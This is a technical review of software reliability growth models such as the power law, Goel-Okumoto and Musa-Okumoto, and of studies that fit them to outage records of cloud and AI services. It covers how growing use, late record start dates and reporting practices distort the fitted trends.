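Software does not wear out, so a program whose code, data and workload stay the same is no more likely to fail in its tenth year than in its first. A program's failure intensity changes because people change the program or use it differently. A fault is an error in the code, and it causes a failure only when someone's use of the program reaches it. A fix removes the fault, and a new release may add others.

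Most models of software reliability assume that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, which testing and use gradually uncover. The power law makes no such assumption, and engineers have used it mostly for hardware. A defence reliability manual from SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, lists Duane's model for hardware and different models for software. *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters of Software Reliability* (2013) includes the power law among common software models, but describes it as a model for testing hardware.

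### How much each fix helps

The simplest fixed-stock model, which Jelinski and Moranda proposed in 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults and that users encounter each one at the same rate b. If engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, the failure intensity after i failures is b(N − i), so every fix lowers the intensity by b.

The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 keeps this idea but, as *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains, makes the total number of faults an expected value, a, instead of a known number. The expected number of faults still undiscovered at time t is a − Λ(t), so the intensity is b[a − Λ(t)]. Solving this with Λ(0) = 0 gives

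Λ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The expected count approaches a and never passes it. The intensity, abe^(−bt), is the log-linear intensity with a negative slope.

The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that early fixes help more than later ones, because users meet the faults in heavily used code first. Each failure lowers the intensity by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, so u = u₀e^(−Λ/α), where u₀ is the intensity at the start. The solution is

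Λ(t) = α ln(1 + u₀t/α).

This count has no limit, and *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) classes the model as "infinite". But the count grows slowly. Once t is large, each doubling of t adds about 0.69α failures.

Under the power law, each doubling of time adds more failures than the one before. With β = 0.5, the failure intensity is inversely proportional to the number of failures so far, so it halves between the 10th failure and the 20th, and again by the 40th. Under the Musa-Okumoto model, it halves after every 0.69α failures.

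### Three curves from the same 22 failures

Crow's papers from the 1970s include the record of a system that failed 40 times in 3,256 units of operating time while under development. The first failure came at time 0.7 and the 22nd at 887. Fitting each model by maximum likelihood to the record up to time 1,000 gives these curves:

- Power law: 22(t/1000)^0.50
- Musa-Okumoto: 7.76 ln(1 + 0.016t)
- Goel-Okumoto: 24.0(1 − e^(−0.0025t))

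| Time | Failures observed | Power law | Musa-Okumoto | Goel-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 15.6 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 23.8 |
| 3,000 | 37 | 38.1 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| 10,000 | – | 69.7 | 39.4 | 24.0 |

At time 1,000 an analyst would have had little reason to prefer one of the three models. The power law's maximized likelihood is 2.3 times that of Musa-Okumoto and 5.8 times that of Goel-Okumoto, which is modest evidence. Yet their forecasts for the next 2,000 units are 16, 8 and 2 failures respectively, and the system failed 15 more times.

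The Goel-Okumoto estimate of the total is also much less certain than the curve suggests. An approximate 95% interval for the limit extends from just above the observed count to about 40, the system's eventual number of failures. Refitting the model to all 40 failures moves the limit from 24 to 43. Both fits imply that testing has found about 92% of the faults. If failures follow a power law with β near 0.5, this percentage will stay roughly the same however long the test lasts, so testing will always appear nearly complete to a manager who uses the model to decide when to stop.

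Crow used this record in papers about the power law, so it is a favorable example for that model. More generally, observations up to time 1,000 are weak evidence about the curve after it. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) gives an example from a failure history known as IBM Entry. A curve fitted to the first 14 days rises ever more steeply throughout that period. When the same curve is extended to 21 days, its growth begins to slow at about day 14.6. The slowdown comes from the formula alone, because the fit used no data from after day 14.

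### A fixed stock with faults of unequal difficulty

Failures of real software show the same weakness in the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. Can, Khmaladze and Laeven (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations*, tested the Jelinski-Moranda model on 129 software failures recorded over 75 days on a single-user workstation at the Centre for Software Reliability. They measured the distance between the observed and fitted counts in three ways, and all three tests rejected the model (p = 0.0012 or less).

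They then tried Littlewood's 1980 model, which also has a fixed stock of faults but lets the discovery rate per remaining fault fall with time. The rate falls because obvious faults are found quickly and subtle ones take much longer. Two of the three tests did not reject this model (p = 0.10 and 0.07), but the third did (p = 0.002).

The two models give different estimates of how many faults remained. Jelinski-Moranda estimates 129.8 faults in total, which leaves about one after the 129 failures. Littlewood's model estimates 144.2, which leaves 15, and its fitted curve implies that about eight of them would appear in another 75 days. So a model with a fixed stock of faults can fit a software failure record reasonably well if it lets later faults be harder to find. Can and colleagues did not fit a power law, which also allows the growth in failures to slow but sets no total.

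### The power law on "software" failure times

In *Bayesian Reliability Analysis Of The Power Law Process*, Alenezi and Tsokos (2020) present the power law as a model of software failure times. However, their data are Crow's 40 failures, which came from a system they describe only as undergoing developmental testing. Their results are useful for judging an estimation method, but they are not evidence that software failures follow a power law.

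For the 40 failures, maximum likelihood gives a β of 0.49, which implies an MTBF of 166 time units at the end of the record. The Bayesian method gives 0.501 and 162. The exact 95% interval for β runs from 0.34 to 0.64, so the choice of method makes almost no difference here.

The Bayesian estimate needs a prior distribution for β. Alenezi and Tsokos follow earlier work that recalculated β after successive failures and fitted a four-parameter Burr distribution to the estimates. They argue that β should be treated as random because its estimate changes with the last failure time. For instance, it is 0.48 if the record stops at the 39th failure. But estimates from a growing sample always change, even when the true value is fixed. The analysis also uses the same 40 failures twice, once for the prior and again for the Bayesian estimate.

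To see how much the prior matters, they simulated records with a true β of 0.705 and averaged the estimates over 10,000 repetitions.

| Method | 20 failures | 40 failures | 160 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.715 |
| Burr prior | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.704 |
| Inverted gamma prior | 0.800 | 0.745 | 0.712 |
| Jeffreys prior (proportional to 1/β) | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.706 |
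| Gaussian kernel prior | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.705 |

With 20 failures, the choice of prior moves the average estimate from 0.67 to 0.80, but with 160 failures it makes little difference. Alenezi and Tsokos conclude that the estimate is sensitive to the prior and recommend the Jeffreys or kernel priors to engineers with no prior knowledge of β.

They also report that the Bayesian estimates are far more accurate than maximum likelihood. At 20 failures, the mean squared error is 0.0029 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.042 with maximum likelihood. Most of this advantage arises because the simulations supply the true scale parameter, which an engineer would not know, to the Bayesian method but not to maximum likelihood. Knowing the scale fixes one point on the curve of expected failures, and the time of the 20th failure then nearly determines β. With the scale known, a calculation of the information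 in 20 failures gives an expected squared error of about 0.0025 without any prior.

### Releases that add faults

A fixed stock of faults is a plausible assumption for a program that stops changing after release. *Empirical evaluation of defect projection models for widely-deployed production software systems* examined the defects that users reported in 22 releases of four systems, including the operating system OpenBSD and the web server Tomcat. A Weibull curve, in which the rate of reports rises and then falls toward zero, fit best for 16 of the releases. Those releases behaved as if each had its own limited supply of defects.

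Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, objects that growth models assume a fixed total number of defects, while operators update online services daily or weekly. Each update can remove old defects and introduce new ones. Tests also improve, so the rate at which engineers find a given defect does not stay constant.

A small change to the Goel-Okumoto model shows what continuous release does to the count. Suppose a service starts with 60 faults, users meet each one at a rate of 0.1 per month, engineers fix it at once, and releases add two new faults per month. The number of faults settles at 20, where two disappear each month and two arrive. The intensity falls from six failures per month to two and stays there:

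u(t) = 2 + 4e^(−0.1t).

The expected count is 52 after one year and 84 after two. Each of the three curves can match those two totals exactly, and they lead to these forecasts:

| | Expected count after 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Service with new faults | 136 | 232 |
| Power law (β = 0.70) | 137 | 222 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 127 | 176 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 117 | 135 |

The Goel-Okumoto curve goes wrong because, as Yim explains, it approaches a limit on total failures that the service does not have. The power law does much better, although it does not represent new releases. Its error appears slowly, and after eight years its intensity is 1.6 failures per month and still falling, while the service stays at two. Adding a constant floor to the power law, as Jones does, would fix this.

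The power law predicts poorly when the trend in failures reverses. If the operator ships faster after two years and adds four faults per month instead of two, the expected number of failures over the next two years is 81, but the power law predicts 53. When β is below 1, the model's failure rate can only fall.

Goel-Okumoto and Jelinski-Moranda assume a fixed stock of faults, which rules them out for a continuously released service, at least over long periods. The power law doesn't make that assumption, but it allows the failure rate to change in only one direction, so it is open to the related objection that faults arrive and disappear at changing rates. A model can still be useful for some purposes despite either objection. According to *A Method for Selecting Software Reliability Growth Model*, the assumptions of growth models are often violated in practice, yet many of the models have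 proved quite robust.

### Seven years of outages at machine-learning services

Yim's own data come from machine-learning services that run on billions of phones, computers and other devices. Staff graded every production incident as negligible, minor, medium, major or huge, and Yim counts those graded medium or higher as outages. Yim publishes the 84 monthly outage counts only as shares of the seven-year total.

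The counts rose in some periods, fell in others, and sometimes stayed high or low for months. They fell markedly after about the 40th month and were relatively stable in the last three years. Faulty code was only one of the causes. In those three years, staff traced 18.6% of outages to experiments, 11.3% to data and 9.0% to migrations, while 57% fitted none of the eight categories. The number of outages during migrations depends on how often engineers move systems to new infrastructure, which a model with a fixed stock of faults cannot represent.

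Yim fitted 56 standard probability distributions to the cumulative share of outages over time, and argues from the results that growth models are too simple for such a service. The beta and wrapped Cauchy distributions, which each have two parameters, fitted best, and Yim concludes that one-parameter models are inadequate. But the Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and power-law growth models also have two parameters. Yim describes the first two in a review of earlier work but fits neither.

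The power law is also missing from the list of 56, so the study does not test it directly. The closest candidate is the beta distribution, because the power law's cumulative share, (t/T)^β, is a beta distribution whose second parameter equals 1. Yim's estimates of the two parameters for the monthly data are 0.84 and 0.75, but the study does not test whether fixing the second at 1 would fit nearly as well. The monthly data are also a weak test, because a uniform distribution, which means a constant rate, fits them with a p-value of 0.98, compared with 0.0004 for the daily data.

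Its forecasts do provide a benchmark. Yim compared four methods, each predicting the next month's total from the months before:

- the previous month's count;
- a moving average of recent months;
- an autoregression, which weights recent months by coefficients estimated from the data;
- TimesFM, a foundation model that its developers had trained on many other time series, such as search trends and Wikipedia page views.

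The first year served as training data and the remaining six as test data. The table gives each method's average error, with its best look-back period, as a percentage of average monthly outages over the seven years.

| Method | Years 2–7 | Years 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous month | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Autoregression | 22.0% | 14.8% |
| Moving average | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Foundation model | 17.6% | 12.8% |

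The foundation model's lead over six years is very small and depends on the look-back period. With seven months of history it beats the best moving average, but with six or eight it does slightly worse. Yim chose these periods by their error on the test months, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. When large errors count more heavily, the foundation model's lead is clearer, at 6.4%, because it adapted faster to spikes and drops. In the last two years, when the counts varied little, the moving average was best.

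Yearly totals were easier to predict than single months because high and low months partly cancel. For outages caused by experiments, forecasts made 12 months ahead missed the seventh year's total by 2% with the moving average, 6% with the autoregression and 9% with the foundation model. For the same reason, a fitted intensity should be judged on periods longer than a month.

To be worth using on such a service, a power law would have to predict better than a moving average, which is in effect a constant intensity estimated from recent data. The last two years probably had too little trend for that. A single power law fitted to all seven years would average the bad early months with the improvement that followed. An analyst could instead fit only the months after the 40th, but would have chosen that month by looking at the counts. A trend test on the shortened record would then reject a constant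 rate too often, because the record starts just before the counts fell.

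## What cloud incident records show when the model is fitted

Yim's counts came from inside the company that runs the services. Outside researchers have to work from press reports or status pages, where operators announce incidents. The main attempt to fit the power law to these public records is the 2017 study by Tola and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

### Incident reports from 106 services

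Between October 31 and November 12, 2016, Tola and colleagues used a program to copy the full incident histories of 145 cloud services. Of these, 142 used one of two common status-page systems, and the other three were Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Each service's history covered three months to three years. The researchers excluded scheduled maintenance. They also dropped services with 15 or fewer incidents because maximum-likelihood estimates from very small samples can be badly biased. That left 106 services with 10,635 incidents, or about 100 each. Ninety-one of these services were applications, such as file sharing, and 15 were infrastructure providers, which rent out computing capacity.

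Only 1,279 of the incidents were outages, which the study calls major. The other 88% were minor incidents, in which the service degraded but kept running. A fitted β therefore mostly describes minor incidents, and the trend in outages alone could differ.

The providers averaged 21 major incidents each and the applications 11, from which Tola and colleagues infer that providers suffer more frequent disruption. But they do not report how long each group's records cover, so the counts can't be converted to rates. A three-year record can contain more incidents than a three-month one even if the service is more reliable.

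The rule of 15 incidents also excludes reliable young services from the sample, because a service with a short record could qualify only if it failed often. The study also assumes that operators report honestly, on the grounds that misleading customers would lose them business. *Cloud Uptime Archive*, by contrast, describes failure reporting as a subjective process.

### A trend in about a third of the services

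Tola and colleagues applied three trend tests to each service.

| Test | Services rejected (of 106) | Applications (of 91) | Providers (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 43 | 36 | 7 |
| MIL-HDBK-189 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| Generalized Anderson-Darling | 34 | 27 | 7 |

If no service had a trend, a 5% test would still reject the no-trend hypothesis for about five of the 106. Thirty-four rejections are far too many to be chance, but up to about five may be false alarms. The study gives no test statistics for individual services, so readers can't tell which. The higher share of rejections among providers, 7 of 15 compared with 27 of 91, could easily be chance.

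Clustered incidents probably explain only a small part of the Laplace and MIL-HDBK-189 rejections, because the generalized Anderson-Darling test, which allows for uneven gaps between incidents, still rejected for 34 services. Slow swings in the failure rate could still be a cause in records of three years or less.

The 72 services for which the generalized test found no trend probably include some that had a real trend but too few incidents for the test to detect it. With 16 incidents, the smallest number in the sample, the MIL-HDBK-189 test detects a β of 0.7 only about 34% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time with 100 incidents.

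Eight services are especially hard to classify. Tola and colleagues also drew total-time-on-test plots, and judged by eye that 56 services had no trend, 24 had a falling failure rate, 18 had a rising one, and eight had the S-shaped curve of a bathtub pattern. For these eight, the MIL-HDBK-189 test rejected a constant rate but the generalized test did not, so the researchers counted them as having no trend, even though they had chosen the generalized test because it can detect rates that change direction.

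One possible explanation is the generalized test's correction for uneven gaps. A service that fails often at the start and end of its record but rarely in the middle has very uneven gaps, so the correction removes part of the evidence for a trend. Alternatively, these services may have had no trend, and their failures just came in bunches. If all eight did have a bathtub pattern, the number of services without a detected trend would fall from 72 to 64.

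### Whether the counts are Poisson

Tola and colleagues conclude that a Poisson process is a valid assumption for more than half of the services. They base this on the 64 services that passed the MIL-HDBK-189 test. For 60 of them, a chi-squared test did not reject the exponential distribution of gaps between incidents that a constant-rate Poisson process requires.

This support is limited. For many of the services, the same test did not reject a gamma, Weibull or lognormal distribution either, so the data do not establish any one of the four. The researchers had to choose between them by taking the smallest test statistic. A constant-rate Poisson process is still a reasonable starting point for a typical service in the sample.

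The study also fitted distributions to the gaps between incidents at 30 services with a fitted trend. The best fit was Weibull for 13 services, gamma for nine, and exponential and lognormal for four each. These results mean little, because the gaps in a Poisson process with a trend do not share one distribution.

To check whether incidents were independent, the researchers measured autocorrelation, the correlation between incident counts in one period and those in earlier periods. They found little or none at any of the services, whether they counted by hour, day, week or month. But a strong trend should produce autocorrelation. A service with 100 incidents in three years and a β of 0.5 would have about 17 in the first month and one or two in the last, on average, so neighboring months would have similar counts. If there was almost no autocorrelation even at the 34 services with a trend,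 either their trends were mild or the check was not sensitive.

Counting by hour also hides any entries that one fault produces within the same hour. Pandey and colleagues report that virtual machine failures at Azure are not independent, since the chance of another failure is highest just after a failure and then gradually declines. Both findings may be right, because a crash that stops hundreds of machines often appears on a status page as a single incident.

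### Fitting curves to the 34 services

For each of the 34 services with a detected trend, Tola and colleagues tried a power law and a log-linear intensity.

| Result | Services | Improving | Deteriorating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Log-linear | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Neither | 4 | – | – |
| No trend detected | 72 | – | – |

The power law described 18 of 106 services, or 17%. Only two of those 18 were infrastructure providers. Of the other five infrastructure providers with a trend, the log-linear model fitted three, and neither model fitted the remaining two.

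The researchers judged each power-law fit by whether the points on a Duane plot looked straight, without a numerical limit for an acceptable fit or a Cramér-von Mises test. A Duane plot can look straight even when the power law is wrong, so some of the 18 might not have passed a formal test, and some of the 12 might have suited a power law equally well.

The study prints the fitted equations for two of the 18 services. The cumulative MTBF, in days, is

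- 3.3t^(−0.22) for service 71, and
- 2.5t^0.83 for service 94.

The exponents are growth slopes, so Crow's β is 1 + 0.22 = 1.22 for service 71 and 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 for service 94. Each time the length of the record doubles, the failure intensity rises by 16% for service 71 and falls by 44% for service 94. A β of 0.17 is extreme because it implies that half of the incidents in a 1,000-day record happened in the first 17 days.

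The equation for service 94 also conflicts with the study's selection rule, under which every service had at least 16 incidents. At day 1,000 it gives a cumulative MTBF of 773 days, or 1.3 incidents since the start. If the slope of 0.83 is right and the record covers three years or less, the coefficient must be about 0.2 or lower, not the printed 2.5. The slope itself is hard to trust without the underlying data.

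Another error affects anyone reusing the fitted scale parameters. Tola and colleagues write the intensity as αt^(−β), where β is the growth slope, and take the height of the Duane line at day 1 to be 1/α. The correct height is (1 − β)/α, so the value they read off as α is Crow's λ. For a service with a slope of 0.83, using λ as α in their intensity formula would make the failure rate almost six times too high.

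Fitting a least-squares line to a Duane plot also overestimates the slope, on average by 0.17 for ten failures and by about 0.05 for 100 incidents. That bias is small compared with a slope of 0.83, but a service with a fitted slope of 0.05 and 100 incidents may not be improving at all. The bias is larger for services with only 16 incidents.

### Why every log-linear fit showed deterioration

Tola and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the cumulative number of incidents against time and took the slope of the line as the growth rate of the intensity. All 12 log-linear fits gave a rising failure rate, but a cumulative count never falls, so the slope is always positive, even for a service that is improving.

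The size of the slope says little about the trend either. Suppose a service's incidents follow a power law with exponent β for T days. A least-squares line through such a plot then has a slope of about (β + 2)/T. For a one-year record, this gives:

| Service | β | Slope per day |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Steady | 1 | 0.008 |
| Deteriorating | 2 | 0.011 |

The 12 slopes in the study lie between 0.004 and 0.017. A perfectly steady service would produce slopes in this range if its record were between about six months and two years long, so the slopes depend more on the length of the record than on whether reliability changed. The generalized test detected a trend in these services, but the log-linear fits do not show its direction.

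The study's own plots confirm that some of the fitted directions are wrong. The 34 services do not include the eight with S-shaped plots, so all of them come from the 42 whose plots showed a steady rise or fall. Only 18 of those 42 plots showed a rise, yet 21 services have deteriorating fits, nine under the power law and 12 under the log-linear model. At least three services that appeared to be improving must therefore have been given a deteriorating fit. The even split among the power-law services is more credible, because a Duane plot can slope either way.

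Tola and colleagues did not test whether the fitted curves predicted later incidents. They could have fitted each curve to the first half of a record and compared its forecast for the second half with a constant-rate forecast. Without such a comparison, the study shows that a power law can describe past incidents at some services, but not that it would help an operator or customer plan for the next year.

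### The Cloutage database and its four-year totals

An earlier study, *Cloud Incident Data*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about trends. Fiondella, Gokhale and Mendiratta (2013) analyzed reports from Cloutage.org, a public database of cloud incidents. They found that outages and security vulnerabilities grew exponentially, while failures during automatic updates grew only linearly and were mostly false positives. According to Tola and colleagues, an exponential with an intercept best fit the intensity of outages and vulnerabilities.

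Like the 12 log-linear fits, this suggests that cloud services were becoming less reliable, but the agreement is weak evidence. Fiondella and colleagues studied incidents across a whole database, and the total would rise at an increasing rate even if every service failed at a constant rate, provided the number of services in the database grew each year.

Tola and colleagues doubted the data for a different reason. They did not know how the incidents had been collected and, more importantly, could not check the data's consistency because Cloutage.org was no longer online. An independent researcher can't repeat the analysis without the original records.

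The database's known history supports their doubt. The Open Security Foundation launched it in July 2010 (Dark Reading, *Open Security Foundation Offers Clearinghouse For Cloud Security Resources*, 2010), and its editors then added incidents from as far back as 1998. Editors searching years later will miss many incidents that they would have recorded at the time. A count that is less complete before the launch than after it will appear to accelerate even if the true rate never changed.

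*Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* based its cloud trends on totals of 39 outages in four years at Heroku, 17 at Amazon and 10 at Microsoft. It credits these counts to Fiondella and colleagues, who published in March 2013. A four-year period ending by then must have started at least 16 months before the database existed, so editors added the records for at least the first third of the period later.

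Even if the totals are complete, constant rates that differ between services would explain them more simply than the paper's trends do. The rates would be 9.75 outages per year at Heroku, 4.25 at Amazon and 2.5 at Microsoft. Both explanations fit the totals perfectly, but for Heroku's fifth year the trend gives about 17 outages and the constant rate about 10. Telling which is right would require the dates of the individual outages.

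Estimates of service downtime also vary by source. Fiondella and colleagues put the availability of cloud services below 99%, and as low as 84% for free services such as email, which would mean 58 days offline per year. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) found in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* that only two of 32 popular internet services averaged below 99%, although ten fell below it in their worst year.

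### A power law fitted to seven years of press reports

Gunawi and colleagues searched the web for news of outages at the 32 services in every month from 2009 to 2015. They read 1,247 news articles and operators' accounts, which described 597 unplanned outages. They sorted the outages by year and by the age of the service, but did not fit a model. They concluded that outages can happen at any service, however mature.

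The yearly counts in their table add up to 576 outages. Fitting a power law to these seven counts, with time measured from the start of 2009, gives a β of 1.10, which would suggest slight deterioration.

| Year | Outages | Expected under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 81 | 68 |
| 2010 | 60 | 78 |
| 2011 | 57 | 82 |
| 2012 | 86 | 84 |
| 2013 | 115 | 86 |
| 2014 | 105 | 88 |
| 2015 | 72 | 90 |

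The model fits poorly. Outages fell by 30% in two years, doubled by 2013 and then fell again, whereas the fitted curve rises slowly throughout. The chi-squared statistic is 30, compared with a 5% critical value of 11 for five degrees of freedom. The variance is about six times what independent outages would produce, so the standard error of β rises from 0.05 to about 0.11 and the estimate of 1.10 is no longer distinguishable from 1.

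A few services also dominate the counts. In 2009, services of a single age accounted for 60 of the 81 outages. One social network averaged 23 outages a year over the seven years, while about half of the services averaged fewer than three. Gunawi and colleagues learned of most of that network's outages from its own press releases, so a trend in the total may reflect what one company chose to announce.

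The counts by age do not establish a trend either, because they combine different services and the number of services of each age changes from year to year. Gunawi and colleagues found relatively few outages at young services and suggest that this is because large, mature services receive more public attention. Fitting a β to each service would require that service's own outage dates, and at three outages per year, seven years would supply only about 21.

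### Studies since 2017

No one appears to have fitted a power law, or any other Poisson intensity that changes over time, to public cloud incident records since Tola and colleagues did. The insurance paper used only totals, not incident dates.

Other work on pricing outages has used models without a trend, in which a service's reliability never improves or deteriorates. *Pricing Cat Bonds for Cloud Service Failures*, which is about bonds whose investors would bear the cost of outages, lists three such models. In two of them, outages arrive at a constant Poisson rate. One of these uses exponential durations and the other Pareto durations, which allow for occasional very long outages. The Pareto version came from outages that customers reported at Google, Amazon, Rackspace, Salesforce and Windows Azure. The third model has Pareto-distributed gaps between outages and lognormal durations, and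 describes measurements at a small company that ran its own cloud.

The closest recent work, *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025), fitted 55 standard distributions to three years of outages at machine-learning services with billions of users. As in Yim's seven-year study, the beta and wrapped Cauchy distributions fitted best, here for daily, weekly and monthly counts. Outages with a single type of cause were even more irregular than the total. These fits describe how a known total was spread over a fixed period. They give no failure intensity beyond that period, so they cannot forecast the next year without a further assumption.

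Tola and colleagues proposed more flexible three-parameter models, which would combine the power law and the log-linear law, and stricter criteria for choosing between models. They did not test how well the fitted models predict later incidents. They published their list of services, so a researcher could run this test wherever the status pages still show old incidents, by fitting each record up to November 2016 and comparing the forecast with the incidents that followed.

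## Growing use, start dates and reporting in service incident counts

Repeating the study by Tola and colleagues with better methods would not settle what each fitted β means, because the estimate depends only on how the recorded incidents are spread over time. That spread changes when more people use a service, when the record starts late, and when the operator changes what it reports. AI services are especially exposed to all three effects because they have grown very fast and keep their own public incident records.

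### Incidents per month and incidents per request

Suppose a service fails at a constant rate c per request, so it is neither improving nor deteriorating. If users send w(t) requests per month when the service is t months old, the failure intensity in calendar time is cw(t). Let use grow as a power of time, w(t) = at^g. Adding up the intensity from launch gives

Λ(t) = c·a·t^(1+g) / (1 + g),

which is a power law with β = 1 + g.

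For example, suppose monthly requests grow by 20 million every month, so that g = 1, and the service fails once per 100 million requests. It then has about 14 incidents in its first year, 43 in its second and 72 in its third. The fitted β is 2, which for a machine would indicate rapid wear, although a request is no more likely to fail in the third year than in the first.

Growing use can also hide an improvement in reliability. If total requests W grow in proportion to t^(1 + g) and the expected number of failures is proportional to W^b, the calendar-time exponent is β = b(1 + g). With b = 0.6, each doubling of total requests cuts the failure rate per request by 24%. But if g = 1, β is 1.2, and incidents per month keep rising.

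Use seldom grows as a power of time. If use doubles every year and the failure rate per request stays constant, the fitted β is about 1.8 for a three-year record and 3.2 for a six-year one.

The remedy is to replace the calendar with a running total of use. If Wᵢ is the number of requests up to incident i and W_T the number by the end of the record, the earlier formula becomes

b̂ = n / Σ ln(W_T/Wᵢ),

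and a value of 1 means that the failure rate per request has not changed. Compute hours are a better measure if requests are getting longer, as they do when customers run AI agents for hours at a time. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark with agent runs of 12 hours or more, divides serving incidents by active run time. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had substantially more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially late in a run.

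Counting failures per request requires a definition of a failed request. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host openly available models, found that some hosts returned error messages with the status code that normally signals success, and others returned empty replies. A client that checked only the codes would miss these failures, and a provider that corrected its codes would seem to have become less reliable.

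### Whether incidents grow in proportion to use

Two studies link rising incident counts to growing use. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) examined eight AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, using public reports up to August 31, 2024. ChatGPT's monthly incidents rose with visits to its website. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal incident database. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, incidents at Microsoft's generative AI services reached nearly ten times their level in the GPT-3.5 period. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the millions of new users.

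Neither study shows that incidents were proportional to use. A faulty configuration can stop a service whether it has a thousand users or a million, so incidents may grow more slowly than requests. Overload can make them grow faster, because it occurs only when demand exceeds capacity. Surfing Complexity's *Grow fast and overload things*, a 2026 blog post about OpenAI and Anthropic, attributes their poor reliability to surges in demand that they could not predict, rather than to how fast they change their software.

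Suppose the request rate w(t) grows as t^g and the failure intensity is proportional to w(t)^k. Calendar counts then have β = 1 + kg, and counts against requests have an exponent of (1 + kg)/(1 + g). If k is 0.5 and g is 1, these exponents are 1.5 and 0.75. An analyst could read the first as deterioration and the second as improvement, although the only change is that the incident rate has risen with the square root of the request rate. The analyst should therefore estimate k instead of assuming that it is 1.

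Use of a service rises and falls within a week while the service hardly ages, so weekly cycles might help separate the effects of use and age on incident counts. Chu and colleagues found more incidents on weekdays than on weekends at OpenAI and Anthropic. Character.AI, which people use mainly for leisure, had fewer on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Incidents at all the services peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time.

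But engineers also work on weekdays, so their changes could contribute to the pattern. *Cloud Uptime Archive* found the same weekday pattern at web and cloud services, with peaks from Tuesday to Thursday, and suggests that new software versions may be the cause. If both use and releases peak in midweek, we cannot use the weekly cycle to separate their effects.

A weekly cycle hardly affects β in a long record. If a service has no trend but has incidents 2.4 times as often on weekdays as on weekends, a record that starts on a Monday would give a β of about 0.90 after two weeks and 0.99 after a year. An analyst can mostly avoid the problem by counting incidents by whole week.

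Slower changes matter more. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI's monthly incident count was correlated with its counts up to three months earlier, and Anthropic's with its count one month earlier. They describe the services as having both weekly and monthly periodicity. But a trend or a slow swing would also produce a correlation that fades steadily as the months get further apart, without any monthly cycle. Tola and colleagues found little or no such correlation at the cloud services they studied.

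### A clock that starts at the first record

The formula for β̂ assumes that the record begins when the system does. For a record that runs from age S to age T, the likelihood must leave out the failures expected before S. The expected number of failures in the record is Λ(T) − Λ(S), so with incidents at ages t₁ to tₙ the likelihood is

L(λ, β) = λ^n β^n (t₁t₂…tₙ)^(β−1) exp(−λ[T^β − S^β]).

Maximizing it gives λ̂ = n/(T^β̂ − S^β̂), where β̂ solves

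n/β + Σ ln tᵢ = n (T^β ln T − S^β ln S) / (T^β − S^β).

If S is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula.

Leaving out S can hide a strong improvement. Take a service with β = 0.5 that has 100 expected incidents in its first year. It has 141 by age two and 173 by age three, so a status page that opens on its second birthday records about 32 in the following year. Of these, 16.7 fall in the first six months and 15.1 in the second. An analyst who starts the clock when the page opens would estimate

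β̂ = ln(31.8/16.7) / ln 2 = 0.93,

or almost no trend. Exact dates don't help, since maximum likelihood with the same clock tends to 0.95.

The opposite mistake is worse. If the analyst measures each incident's age from launch but keeps the formula for a complete record, the two missing years count as years without incidents, and β̂ comes out at about 5.1.

Starting the clock late adds little error to a short forecast but more to a long one. In the example, the fit with the late clock predicts 30 incidents in the next year, compared with a true expectation of 27. Over the next five years it predicts 143, compared with 110.

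Using the right likelihood removes the bias but can't replace the missing data. The precision of β̂ depends on how widely the logarithms of the service's age at each incident are spread, and between ages two and three years they are close together. With 32 incidents in that year, the standard error of β̂ is about 1.5, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 7,300 incidents. The same service's complete three-year record, with 173 incidents, would give a standard error of 0.04.

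A large count from a short period gives little information about β. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents that occurred between April and June 2025 at a Microsoft service that runs AI models. The service had been running for at least a year by the end of June. Even if every date were known, the standard error of β̂ would be about 1 or more.

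### Late records of AI services

AI services were different ages when their public records began. In the data of Chu and colleagues, outage records begin in February 2021 for OpenAI's API, February 2023 for ChatGPT (launched in late 2022), July 2023 for Anthropic's services and October 2023 for Character.AI. Anthropic's written incident reports start in March 2023, more than three months before its outage calendar, so even one company's records can have two values of S.

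Differences in the length of the period covered also affect averages. Chu and colleagues report a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 5.6 days for OpenAI's API, averaged over 43 months, and 5.2 days for Anthropic's, averaged over 14 months. If incidents at OpenAI's API were becoming more frequent, its average would overstate its current MTBF more than Anthropic's would.

Records on websites that copy status pages start later still. Pingoru (2026), one such site, began tracking Anthropic's chatbot Claude.ai in April 2026, and Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) starts in the same month.

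| 2026 | Claude.ai incidents | OpenAI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| April | 36 | 31 |
| May | 36 | 30 |
| June | 43 | 31 |
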